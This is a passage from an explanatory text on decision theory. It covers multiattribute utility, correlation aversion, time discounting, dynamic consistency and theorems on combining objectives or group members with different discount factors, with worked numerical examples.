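Fishburn observed that many procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly, though he did not think rationality required it. His 1968 survey gives the example of someone who will eat steak or lobster tonight and steak or lobster tomorrow. One gamble gives equal chances of steak both nights or lobster both nights. Another gives equal chances of steak then lobster or lobster then steak. Each dinner is equally likely to be steak or lobster under both gambles, so independence implies indifference between them, but someone who enjoys variety will prefer the second. Harsanyi's Pareto indifference also implies indifference between them if each objective depends on just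 one dinner, so a person who likes variety should reject it for objectives defined as "tonight's dinner" and "tomorrow's dinner".

A weaker condition allows attributes to interact. *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1971) calls one attribute *utility independent* of another if the agent's preferences between lotteries over the first are the same at every fixed level of the second. For example, someone may accept the same gambles with her health whether her job is good or bad, even if health is worth more to her when the job is good.

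Suppose that each of two attributes is utility independent of the other. Let u₁ and u₂ be their separate utility functions, scaled from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best.

1. With the second attribute fixed, the agent's overall utility represents the same preferences between lotteries as u₁. VNM utilities are unique up to zero and unit, so overall utility must be a constant plus a multiple of u₁.
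2. For the same reason, with the first attribute fixed, overall utility is a constant plus a multiple of u₂.
3. The only functions that satisfy both conditions have the form a + b·u₁ + c·u₂ + d·u₁u₂.
4. Let U be 0 when both attributes are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Let k₁ be its value when only the first is at its best, and k₂ its value when only the second is. Then a = 0, b = k₁, c = k₂ and d = 1 − k₁ − k₂.

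The result is the two-attribute form associated with Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

For two attributes, the agent needs to find only two single-attribute functions and two numbers. For more than two, Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which utility is either additive or multiplicative. Each condition concerns trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, so a person can check it without imagining changes in every attribute at once.

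### Complements and substitutes

The last term of the formula describes how the attributes interact. Suppose each attribute is either at its best or at its worst, and compare two coin tosses.

| k₁ and k₂ | Both at their best, or neither | First alone, or second alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 each | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 each | 0.5 | **0.6** |

When k₁ and k₂ are both 0.4, the second attribute raises utility by 0.4 on its own and by 0.6 if the agent already has the first. The attributes are then *complements*, like money and time to travel, and the agent prefers an even chance of both or neither to being sure of one. When both constants are 0.6, the second attribute adds 0.6 on its own but only 0.4 on top of the first. This makes them *substitutes*, as close friends and close family are for someone who mainly wants company, and the agent prefers to be sure of one. Utility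 is additive only when k₁ + k₂ = 1.

Economists call the preference for being sure of one good outcome *correlation aversion*. *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science* (2010) describes it as a liking for hedging, because the agent wants good luck in one area to accompany bad luck in the other. Peter and Rey (2022), in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking*, extend the definition to undesirable attributes, where it is easy to get the pairing backwards. With income and pain, hedging means pairing high income with severe pain and low income with little pain.

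An agent can have this preference even if the areas aren't substitutes in the everyday sense. Suppose it values success in work at 1 and success in family life at 1, whatever happens in the other area, but is cautious about the total, so its VNM utility is the square root of the sum. A toss between both successes and neither has an expected utility of about 0.71, while one success for certain has a utility of 1. The agent prefers the certain success because it is cautious, although it ranks outcomes without risk by adding the two values.

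The same is true of both agents in the table. With constants of 0.4, ranking outcomes by U is the same as ranking them by (2 + u₁)(2 + u₂), and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. With constants of 0.6, 5U = 9 − (3 − u₁)(3 − u₂), and taking logarithms of the product again gives an additive ranking. In both cases, the ranking of certain outcomes is additive, so the interaction affects choices only when the agent faces risk.

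The *cross derivative* measures how the benefit of a little more of one attribute changes as the other increases. Here it has the same sign as 1 − k₁ − k₂. Eeckhoudt, Pagani and Peluso note that economists have used this sign both to describe risk aversion and to identify complements and substitutes. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) discusses S. F. Richard's 1975 definition, which treats the liking for hedges as risk aversion itself. As with the square root of free time, the agent needs to decide which description is right only if it wants to read k₁ and k₂ as facts about how work and family affect each other.

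### Separate values and separate decisions

Even if an agent's value is a sum over areas of life, it may not be able to decide about each area separately. Suppose it has 100 hours to divide between work and family. Spending x hours on work is worth 6√x, and spending y hours on family is worth 8√y. The value from each area is highest when that area gets all 100 hours, so the agent can't pick the best plan for both.

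The total value is highest when one more hour would add the same value in either area. The gain from an extra hour is 3/√x for work and 4/√y for family. These gains are equal at x = 36 hours of work and y = 64 hours with family, which gives a total value of 36 + 64 = 100. Giving each area 50 hours yields about 99, so an even split loses little in this example.

At the best division, an extra hour is worth 0.5 in either area. If the agent subtracts 0.5 from each area's value for every hour spent there, it can plan the two areas separately. The best plan for work maximizes 6√x − 0.5x, which gives x = 36. The best plan for family maximizes 8√y − 0.5y, which gives y = 64. Together, the two plans use exactly 100 hours.

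An agent can find the price by trial and error. A price of 0.4 is too low because the two plans would require about 156 hours, and 0.6 is too high because they would use only about 69. The price also depends on the budget, and would fall to 0.25 with 400 hours to divide. It plays the same role as the cut-off price per life in Robert's hospital and has the same weakness when the choices come in large pieces. It also leaves out side effects. If long hours at work damage the agent's health, the agent has to count both the damage and the hours against work.

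Conversely, an agent can sometimes decide separately about areas whose values interact. Suppose it has the Keeney–Raiffa utility function with both constants at 0.4, and it must choose one gamble with its health and another with its career. If the gambles are statistically independent and draw on no common budget, its expected utility is

0.4E₁ + 0.4E₂ + 0.2E₁E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values of u₁ and u₂. Raising E₁ always helps, whatever E₂ is, so the agent should choose the health gamble with the highest E₁ and the career gamble with the highest E₂. Keeney makes a related point. Under these conditions, the agent can replace the gamble in each area with the certain level that it finds equally good there.

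Ranking things one at a time can go wrong even within a single area. *Separability*, an earlier version of Schwarz's chapter, asks why a student shouldn't rank all the available courses and sign up for the top four. One reason is that the top two might teach much the same material, so the second would add little. The student should compare sets of four courses, unless the value of each course is independent of the others she takes.

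### Dividing donations

Dividing 100 hours into 36 and 64 is consistent with Nisan's advice that small donors should give to a single charity. A person's own hours make up most of what she puts into her family life, while her donation is a tiny part of a charity's income.

Suppose two charities do good worth 6√x and 8√y, where x and y are their total incomes in millions of pounds. Each already has £50 million from other people. Another million would add about 0.42 at the first charity and 0.57 at the second. A donor with £1,000 who wants to do the most good in total should give all of it to the second, because her gift is too small to change those figures noticeably. If she splits it equally, she does 7/8 as much good. The second charity would have to receive almost £39 million more before the next pound did as much good at the first.

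A foundation with £50 million to give, by contrast, does best by giving £46 million to the second charity and £4 million to the first. Many small donors who reason alike can have the same effect as a foundation. If 50,000 people with £1,000 each all choose the second charity, its income rises to £100 million, and the last few million would have done more good at the first. They would do more good if 4,000 of them gave to the first charity instead, or if each gave it 8% of her donation.

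A donor who wants her small gift to add the most to the expected total good should give it all to the charity where she expects a pound to do more, even if she is unsure which charity is better. Splitting the gift makes the results of her own giving less variable, but it hardly affects the risk to the people the charities serve, since nearly all the money comes from others. She has a reason to split if she is averse to the risk that her own gift achieves nothing, but then she cares about something besides the total good.

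She may also care about her own part in each cause. If she wants to thank both the hospital that treated her father and the school that taught her, the value of an extra pound to either may depend on how much *she* has already given it, and fall as she gives more. Her donation then works like the 100 hours, and dividing even a small one can be best. Dividing it could also be best if she has no single aggregate and settles conflicts between her values by a bargain, as in the division of hours between music and Italian.

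Sometimes the terms of giving are a reason to split a donation. Suppose the donor's employer will match her gifts up to £500 per charity. If she gives all £1,000 to the second charity, it receives £1,500. If she gives £500 to each, each receives £1,000, and the total good is about a sixth higher.

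## Dividing one utility function by time horizon

An agent can count both its short-term and long-term interests in a single utility function over whole histories, meaning complete sequences of what happens from now on. The present and the future still compete, much as work and family compete for the same hours, but the agent does not have to choose which one to serve, as people often suggest when they describe this conflict.

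### Three plans

Someone might score each of three plans for the next thirty years on its value in the near, middle and far future, each a decade long.

| Plan | Near | Middle | Far | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | **12** |
| Q | 6 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 11.2 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 9 | **19** | 6.9 |

Each plan is best on one horizon, so all three are Pareto-optimal. An agent with equal weights chooses R, and an agent with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 chooses P. Each agent counts every horizon and maximizes one function.

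The agent still has to choose one plan for all three periods, even though its utility is divided into three parts. What it does in the first decade, such as training for a job or spending its savings, affects all three scores, so no plan scores (10, 10, 9). If it considered only its near-term interests when planning the first decade and left the rest for later, it would choose P and score only 4 and 0 in the later periods.

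So far the weights could be any three positive numbers. To narrow them down, we need an assumption about how the agent's preferences change when it has to wait longer.

### From stationarity to a discounted sum

A *time stream* lists what happens in each period, such as a person's pleasure today, tomorrow and the day after. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats each day as an attribute and applies Debreu's theorem. If the person's preferences between streams are strongly separable, utility is a sum of subvalues, one for each day. Strong separability alone would allow her to care only about what happens on Tuesdays, because the same pleasure can have a different subvalue on different days.

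Stationarity rules that out. Preferences are *stationary* if adding the same outcome to the start of two streams, which delays everything else by one period, never changes their ranking. Someone with stationary preferences who prefers a concert today to a dinner tomorrow also prefers the concert in thirty days to the dinner in thirty-one. The discounted sum follows in four steps.

1. By strong separability, the utility of a stream (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …
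2. Put the same outcome in front of every stream. It adds the same amount to every total, so the ranking of the delayed streams depends only on V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + V₄(x₃) + …
3. By stationarity, the two sums rank all streams alike. Since subvalues are unique apart from their zeros and a common unit, each function in the second sum must be the same positive multiple δ of its counterpart in the first (once we have set the zeros to match). So V₂ = δV₁, V₃ = δV₂, and so on.
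4. Writing u for V₁, we get

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = u(x₁) + δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃) + …

The number δ is the *discount factor*, by which the agent multiplies value for each period of delay.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in 1937 without deriving it from preferences. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from postulates about consumption programs over an infinite future. Besides stationarity, he assumed continuity, the existence of a best and a worst program, no complementarity between periods, and sensitivity, which means that a change in the first period alone can change a program's utility. From these he proved that the agent must be impatient, at least for broad classes of programs.

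*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) shows that, apart from technical conditions, the discounted sum requires only stationarity and the assumption that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. Stationarity extends this independence from the first two periods to the rest.

Bleichrodt and his co-authors also corrected a problem with Koopmans's assumption that the agent can rank every conceivable program, which unintentionally implies that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Without limits, some programs have an infinite total. If value grows by 3% a year and the annual discount factor is 0.98, each year adds more to the total than the one before, since 0.98 × 1.03 is above 1. They therefore restrict the theorem to programs whose very remote future makes little difference to the agent's preferences.

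The same problem explains why an infinite future requires impatience. With δ = 1, a value of 1 every day forever adds up to infinity, and so does a value of 2 on the first day and 1 every day after that. The sum can't rank the second stream higher, although it is better on one day and worse on none. Koopmans later said in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that no utility function over all consumption paths, whether or not it is a sum, can be neutral about timing and also meet his other postulates.

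Some people take this as a moral defence of discounting. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a commentary on the theorem, describes a society that could starve its first generation to death in return for a tiny gain to every later one. Without discounting, the endless gains would outweigh the deaths. Discounting can prevent this, but it could also justify environmental damage whose effects arrive millions of years from now. This dilemma depends on an infinite future and on a ranking of every possible path. An agent with a finite future can use a discount factor of 1, or even higher, because its totals will still be finite.

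### Value now and the position one is left in

After the first term, every term of the discounted sum contains at least one δ. Taking it out gives the *recursive form*:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = u(x₁) + δ · U(x₂, x₃, …)

A plan's value is its value now plus the discounted value of the position it leaves the agent in. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decade, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Value now | Value of the position after a decade | Total |
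|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Q | 6 | 11.8 | **16.6** |
| R | 2 | 16.1 | 16.5 |

The agent narrowly chooses Q. It would choose P if its discount factor were below about 0.56 per decade (about 0.944 per year), and R if the factor were above about 0.91 per decade (about 0.991 per year).

In this form, the long term enters today's decision as a single number for each position. That number serves the same purpose as the price per hour that let an agent plan work and family separately. Someone who knows what each position is worth can plan the coming decade without replanning all the later ones. But she has to work out those values first, and they depend on what she will do once she reaches each position. If the future is uncertain, she uses the expected value of the next position, as in QuantEcon's *Nonlinear Valuation*, a textbook chapter on how to value streams of rewards.

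Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, find the recursive form an unsatisfactory account of how people care about their future. If you have just won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks, the recursive form implies that you care about the trip today only because you will care about it next week. They see no reason why you shouldn't also care directly about how well off you will be during the trip.

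But an agent that cares directly about its well-being at every later date will weigh the same periods differently as time passes. Suppose there are three periods, and well-being in each is the value of that period plus half of the next period's well-being plus a quarter of the well-being in the period after that. In period 1, the agent gives the values of periods 2 and 3 equal weight, one half each, because period 3 counts for a quarter directly and another quarter through period 2's well-being. Once period 2 arrives, the agent gives period 3 only half the weight of period 2.

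Galperti and Strulovici regard this as a natural result of looking ahead, and it may describe many people. But planning this way counts some value more than once, like the list that counted a short commute three times, because period 2's well-being already includes some of period 3's value. The recursive form counts each period's value once.

### How much weight each horizon gets

Over an infinite future with a constant annual discount factor δ, the first n years carry 1 − δⁿ of the total weight.

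| Annual factor | First 10 years | Years 10 to 50 | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 4% | 95% |

A small change in the annual factor therefore moves most of the weight from one horizon to another. Two people with factors of 0.95 and 0.99 would hardly disagree about next year, but the first gives 8% of the weight to the years after the first fifty, and the second gives them 60%.

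These shares of the weight equal shares of the value only if every year is equally good. If value grows by 2% a year, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 gets about 27% of its total from the first ten years, 52% from the next forty and 21% from the rest.

The factor can also reflect something other than a preference for the present. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a research review, uses "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. It uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen. A woman who has a 1% chance of dying each year, and cares equally about every year she is alive, will plan with a factor of 0.99. A student with no time preference may still prefer £100 now to £110 after graduation, because he is poorer now and each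 pound does him more good.

### Plans that survive the passage of time

Next year, the same dates will be closer to the agent. It is *dynamically consistent* if it later still prefers the plan it preferred at the start. According to the result associated with economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), this depends on whether the agent attaches its weights to calendar dates or to delays from the present.

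Weights on calendar dates are always consistent, whatever pattern they follow. An author might give 2030 twice the weight of 2031 because her book comes out in 2030. She will use the same ratio whether she is planning in 2027 or in 2029, so the passage of time never gives her a reason to change her plan.

If weights attach to delays rather than to dates, a date's weight changes as it approaches. Let D(k) be the weight on a delay of k periods. When two successive dates are k and k + 1 periods away, the agent trades them off at the ratio D(k + 1)/D(k). A period later, it uses D(k)/D(k − 1). For the agent never to change its mind, these ratios must all equal the same number δ. Since D(0) = 1, this gives D(k) = δᵏ, so weights on delays are dynamically consistent only if they are exponential.

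A plan can fail when someone gives full weight to today and a weight of 0.8 to every later day. For example, she might have to choose between a treat worth 10 on Friday and one worth 11 on Saturday.

| | 10 on Friday | 11 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 8 | **8.8** |
| Judged on Friday | **10** | 8.8 |

On Monday she plans to wait, but on Friday she takes the smaller treat. She would pay a small fee on Monday to swap Friday's treat for Saturday's, and another on Friday to swap back. Like the diner who paid to change pizzas, she would end up with her original treat and less money.

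Strotz proposed that such an agent should choose the best of the plans she will actually carry out. Suppose that on Monday she can also book a treat worth 10.5 on Saturday, with no option to cancel. By Monday's weights, the booking is worth 8.4. Keeping the choice open will get her only 8, although she hopes for 8.8. If she can predict her own behaviour, she should book.

A reversal can also favour the future. The earlier weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 cause such a reversal if they apply to delays. Suppose that after the first decade the agent can choose between the rest of plan Q, worth 10 in the second decade and 2 in the third, and the rest of plan R, worth 8 and then 9. At the start of the first decade, it prefers the rest of Q, by 5.2 to 4.9. When the second decade begins, it prefers the rest of R, by 12.5 to 11, because the third decade now has half the weight of the second instead of a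 fifth.

Galperti and Strulovici point out that people often confuse dynamic consistency with stationarity. An agent's preferences are stationary if delaying every option by the same amount would not change how it ranks them now. They are dynamically consistent if the agent ranks the same options the same way at different times. The author who gives extra weight to 2030 is consistent, but her preferences are not stationary, since delaying everything by a year would move different events into 2030. The two conditions are equivalent for an agent that uses the same rule at every date.

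### Habits and the order of events

A discounted sum cannot represent a taste for variety, such as wanting steak one night and lobster the next. Frederick and colleagues note that Samuelson and Koopmans both saw no good reason to rule such tastes out. Samuelson's example was that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow could affect his choice between wine and milk today.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also uses a wine example, about a person who likes an occasional glass but not one every day. She prefers wine today to no wine today, but her preference reverses if we add a day with wine to the start of both streams. Her preferences are therefore neither separable nor stationary.

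We can represent her preferences if each day's description includes whether she drank wine that day and the day before. Today's choice is then part of tomorrow's description, so the descriptions can't vary independently and Debreu's theorem no longer applies. The recursive form still works if the agent's position includes what she drank yesterday. Suppose a glass is worth 3 after a day without wine and −1 after a day with it. If she had no wine yesterday, a glass today is worth 3 but lowers the value of a glass tomorrow from 3 to −1. Her total is still a sum, but she can't plan one day without considering the next.

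The order of good and bad periods is harder to handle. An improving life whose nine stages are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 has the same undiscounted total, 45, as a declining life with those stages in reverse. With a discount factor of 0.9 per stage, the declining life scores 34.9 and the improving one 26.4. Many people would rather have the improving life, but it gets the higher discounted sum only if the factor is above 1.

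Such a factor would also make them want to postpone every pleasure, which is not what they mean. They could instead count improvement as a separate objective, but this has the same drawback as listing equality among friends. Anticipation explains some cases. Someone who looks forward to a party enjoys it for longer if it comes later, and someone who dreads a colonoscopy may want it over with. In these cases, the pleasure and the dread belong to the days when they are felt, and a sum can include them.

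### Risks that last and risks that average out

Additivity also has consequences for risk. QuantEcon describes an employee who will spend each day's wage on the day she earns it. Her employer offers to set her daily wage at 10,000 or 1, either by a single coin toss that fixes it for life or by a new toss every day. If her utility is a discounted sum, she must be indifferent, because both options give her the same even chance of either wage on any given day. Most people would surely take the daily tosses, which make a life of poverty almost impossible. This preference is again correlation aversion, here across days instead of areas of life.

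The sum also can't represent an agent that is very cautious about risk but doesn't mind spending more in some years than in others, because the curve of u determines both attitudes.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin popularized a formula that separates them. It belongs to a wider family that David Kreps and Evan Porteus defined in 1978:

Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^α + β(E[Vₜ₊₁^γ])^(α/γ)]^(1/α)

Here cₜ is consumption in period t, and Vₜ is the value of the agent's position at that time. The agent first replaces its uncertain next position with a certain one it finds equally good, and γ sets how cautious it is when doing this. It then combines the value of that certain position with present consumption, where β sets the weight of the future and α sets how willing the agent is to accept uneven consumption over time. When α = γ, the formula ranks plans in the same order as a discounted sum.

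Suppose a job lasts two years and pays either 4 or 16 each year. The table gives the steady wage that the agent finds as good as each arrangement when both years have equal weight and α = 1/2.

| Arrangement | γ = 1/2 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One toss sets the wage for both years | 9 | 6.4 |
| One toss per year, both made at the start | 9 | **7.5** |
| One toss per year, each made as the year begins | 9 | 6.9 |

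The agent in the first column adds up utility over time and is indifferent. The more cautious agent prefers separate tosses, as the employee did. But it also prefers to have both tosses at the start, and would pay to hear the result early, even though it can't use the information and the chances of each pair of wages are the same. So it doesn't maximize the expected utility of wage histories, because that depends only on the chances of each history.

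An agent that applies a VNM utility function to the two-year value as a whole can dislike lasting bad luck without caring when it learns the outcome. To stay dynamically consistent, it must generally take the past into account when it chooses. After a first year at 16, a second year at 4 would do it little harm, so it can take more risk than after a first year at 4. Its single utility function covers whole histories and doesn't divide into a part for each year.

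### How people choose

The discounted sum became the standard model despite the doubts of the economists who developed it. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. By 2002, experimenters had tested nearly all of the model's assumptions and found each one false in at least some situations. Estimates of people's discount rates varied enormously, both between and within studies. People also discount gains more than losses and small amounts more than large ones.

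The best-known departure is that impatience decreases with delay, as it did for the person who planned to wait until Saturday. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2009), in *Non-hyperbolic time inconsistency*, agree that this is the prevailing finding, especially in aggregate data. But individuals vary, and the usual formulas for decreasing impatience cannot fit someone whose impatience increases.

Other choices fit neither pattern. Blavatskyy (2015), in *Intertemporal choice with different short-term and long-term discount factors*, discusses an experiment by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Most subjects preferred $607.07 in June 2005 to $467 a year earlier. Most also preferred $467 on 16 June 2005 to $467.39 on the following day. If utility is proportional to money, anyone who won't wait a day for 39 cents has a daily factor below 0.9992. Over a year, this compounds to less than 0.74, but waiting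 for the $607.07 requires a factor above 0.76. The subjects were too impatient about one day to be so patient about a year. (Perhaps they thought 39 cents too little to bother with.)

Frederick and colleagues add that people don't usually regard these departures as mistakes. This matters most for habit and for the order of events, where the model leaves out something people value. It is a weaker defence of reversals, because the person who takes Friday's treat overrules her own judgment from Monday.

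### Changing tastes and finite lives

The theorems so far keep u fixed, but tastes change, and a public body may have new officials with new priorities while its discount rates stay the same. Webb (2026) considers this case in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*. Each official ranks outcomes by their own current utility but applies the same schedule of weights to delays. The officials may disagree about what counts as an improvement, but when they agree that something does, the schedule alone determines when they would most like to have it. At a constant 2% a year, the first ten years carry 18% of the total weight and the next fifteen carry 21%, so every official must prefer having any given improvement for those fifteen years to having it for the first ten.

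Webb proves that these judgments about timing stay consistent as the years pass only if the discount rate is constant. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2023 guidance met this condition, with a rate of 2%. The British Treasury uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for 31 to 75 years and 2.5% after that. Suppose the Treasury discounts each year of delay at the rate for that year, and compares a benefit of £100 million in 40 years with one of £103.2 million in 41. It prefers to wait, because 3.2% is more than 3%. Twenty years later, the benefits are 20 and 21 years away, so the rate between them is 3.5% and the Treasury prefers the earlier one.

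Koopmans's infinite future doesn't fit a person either. A person has fewer years left each year, so she can't literally have the same preferences at 30 and at 80. Peitler (2023), in *Axiomatizing Preferences over Varying Time Horizons*, connects her preferences at different ages with two conditions. *Constancy* means that how she decides doesn't depend on her past or on how many later years the decision leaves unaffected. *Consistency* means that she ranks two futures the same way before and after the year that leads up to them.

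If she maximizes expected utility at every age, has at least three periods to live and cares about the order of events, these conditions imply a discounted sum with the same u and δ throughout her life. δ can be above or below 1. If she doesn't care about order, her utility is either a plain sum or, apart from a possible change of sign, a product of the values of the periods. In her last year she has no future to weigh, so u is her utility function for what happens that year.

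Peitler also considers lives of different lengths, which matter to someone deciding whether to smoke. If she also doesn't care whether an extra year follows a good year or a bad one, we can choose u so that a year has a positive value exactly when she would rather live through it than have her life end just before.

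## Combining objectives that discount the future at different rates

A discounted sum applies one discount factor to everything the agent values, but people can discount some things faster than others. Someone may badly want dessert tonight and hardly care about dessert next month, yet care almost as much about her health next year as about her health today. An agent that adds up two such objectives with fixed weights can keep abandoning its plans, even though it would stick to them if it had either objective alone.

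### Work and play

Pitis gives the example of an agent that either works or plays in each period. Playing is worth 0.5 on one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working is worth 0.3 on the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
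| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. Judged from the first period, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3 in that period, but playing is worth 0.25 and working 0.27 in the second. Working is also worth more in every later period.

But if the agent plans again in the second period, with the same weights now counted from that period, playing now is worth 0.5 and working now is worth 0.3. It therefore plays and intends to start work in the third period. It does the same in every later period, and so follows the worst of the four plans.

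This result is bad by the agent's own standards, because at every date it values working from then on at 3.00 and playing from then on at 1.00. Foreseeing the problem doesn't solve it, because playing today is better by 0.2 whatever the agent chooses later, as long as those later choices don't depend on what it does today. The agent would need some way to bind itself.

### Why fixed weights fail

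Pitis proved a general theorem about combining objectives over time. It has four conditions.

1. *VNM axioms*: the ranking for each objective and the overall ranking satisfy them.
2. *Dynamic consistency*: these rankings don't change their verdict on a plan once the agent has begun it.
3. *Pareto indifference*: if two plans are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.
4. *Technical conditions*: the method of combining objectives works whatever their discount factors are, and every objective can affect the result.

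Preferences also depend only on the current state and on what happens next, not on how the agent got there.

**Theorem.** If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no method of combining objectives satisfies all these conditions.

The proof calculates the same difference in two ways. By Harsanyi's theorem, overall value is a weighted sum, with weights w₁ and w₂ for two objectives. The first two conditions give every value a recursive form that multiplies the value of the next position by a discount factor. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the objectives' discount factors, and δ the overall one.

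1. Take two plans that begin with the same action. When the rest of each plan begins, let the first be better by D₁ on objective 1 and by D₂ on objective 2.
2. Discount these differences first, and then add them up. The first plan is better today by w₁δ₁D₁ + w₂δ₂D₂.
3. Now add them up first, and then discount. The first plan is better today by δ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
4. The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. A pair with D₂ = 0 and D₁ ≠ 0 gives δ₁ = δ. A pair with D₁ = 0 and D₂ ≠ 0 gives δ₂ = δ. So δ₁ = δ₂.

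The theorem therefore leaves room only for objectives that share a discount factor.

Assuming the agent in the example will do the same things afterwards whether it plays or works tomorrow, playing is better than working by 0.5 on one objective and worse by 0.3 on the other. The overall difference is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 when judged today, but 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when judged tomorrow with the same weights. A single positive discount factor can't produce this change of sign.

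Pitis leaves open whether a single discount factor is correct for every objective. Using a single factor would remove the conflict but might change what the agent ought to do. With a factor of 0.9 for both objectives, always playing would be worth 5.00 and would be the best plan.

### Weights that change over time

The agent can keep both discount factors if its preferences may depend on the past. The weights in step 3 can then differ from those in step 2. If w₁′ and w₂′ are the weights after the first action, the two steps agree when

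w₁δ₁ = δw₁′ and w₂δ₂ = δw₂′.

So each period the agent should multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. (It can also rescale all the weights together, since only their ratio affects its choice.)

After one period of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work, as it planned. Play's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 36% after one period, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten.

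The agent needs a memory to follow this rule, because it faces the same two actions in every period and its surroundings don't show whether it has already played. If it responds only to its surroundings, it must always play, always work or use the same lottery every time. If it plays with probability 10% in each period, for example, it expects 0.1 from play and 2.7 from work. Playing once and then working gives 0.5 and 2.7, so it dominates the lottery.

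The agent needs to remember only one number for each objective, the factor by which that objective's weight has changed so far, rather than everything it has done. If the discount factors are constant, it needs to know only how many periods have passed, because the weights depend on nothing else. But Pitis's result also covers discount factors that depend on the state and the action, and then two histories of the same length can lead to different weights. He concludes that, for machines that learn from rewards, the reward for an action may also have to depend on past actions.

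*Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) completes the proof of a related theorem about groups, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in the last week of his life. In the theorem, a group chooses an environmental policy that depends only on the current state of the world. Its members all have different discount factors, and any state can follow any other. If the policy is efficient, it is one member's favourite policy in every state.

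The reason is again that the weights shift. An efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities today. As time passes, it must also maximize the sums with updated weights, in which the most patient member with any weight counts for more and more. A policy that never changes can do this only if it is that member's favourite. (We have to compare it with plans that do change. In the example of work and play, no lottery that the agent repeats forever dominates another.)

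The group could avoid this result if the state recorded the date, since its policy could then favour impatient members early and patient ones later. Milgrom rules this out partly because Arrow held that the date should be irrelevant to environmental policy.

### Groups that share a future

Economists have known since the 1960s that groups have trouble finding a single discount rate. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, trace the observation to Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein. Suppose a couple share everything, and their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. If the partners count equally, a benefit they both enjoy k periods from now has an average weight of (0.5ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ)/2.

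| Delay | Average weight | Factor for the latest period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The discount factor for each further period keeps rising towards 0.9, because the impatient partner cares so little about distant periods that the patient one decides nearly every comparison between those periods.

The couple are therefore *present-biased*, meaning they are less patient about the next period than about later ones. They would take a benefit of 10 today over one of 14 tomorrow, because 10 + 10 is more than 14 × 1.4. Yet they would rather have 14 in two days than 10 tomorrow. If they use equal weights again tomorrow, they will change their minds and take the 10. Jackson and Yariv prove that this bias arises whenever a group with a common utility function adds up its members' discounted utilities and at least two members with different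 discount factors have positive weight.

If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a delay of k periods is 1/(1 + k). This is the hyperbolic discounting formula, a standard way to model present bias in individuals. An economist who treated the population as one person could therefore find present bias even if nobody had it. Experiments that find decreasing impatience in aggregate data could mislead for the same reason.

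Martin Weitzman (2001) modelled discount rates with a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. If the average rate is 4% a year and the standard deviation is 3%, averaging the weights that group members give to future outcomes yields a discount rate of 4% for the immediate future, about 1.9% for a delay of 50 years and 1.2% for 100 years.

A falling discount rate doesn't always cause reversals. Suppose that someone values an offer only if it is still open, and thinks it equally likely that the offer has a 50% or a 90% chance of surviving each day. Her chances for the first three days are 70%, 76% and 81%, the same figures as the couple's. But if the offer survives the first day, the 90% hypothesis becomes more likely, in a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5. Her chance for the next day is now 76%, as she expected, so she has no reason to change her plan. Here, Bayes' rule updates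 her probabilities in exactly the way that Pitis updates weights. (The biologist Peter Sozou had shown in 1998 that uncertainty about such risks can produce hyperbolic discounting.)

### Consistency and dictatorship

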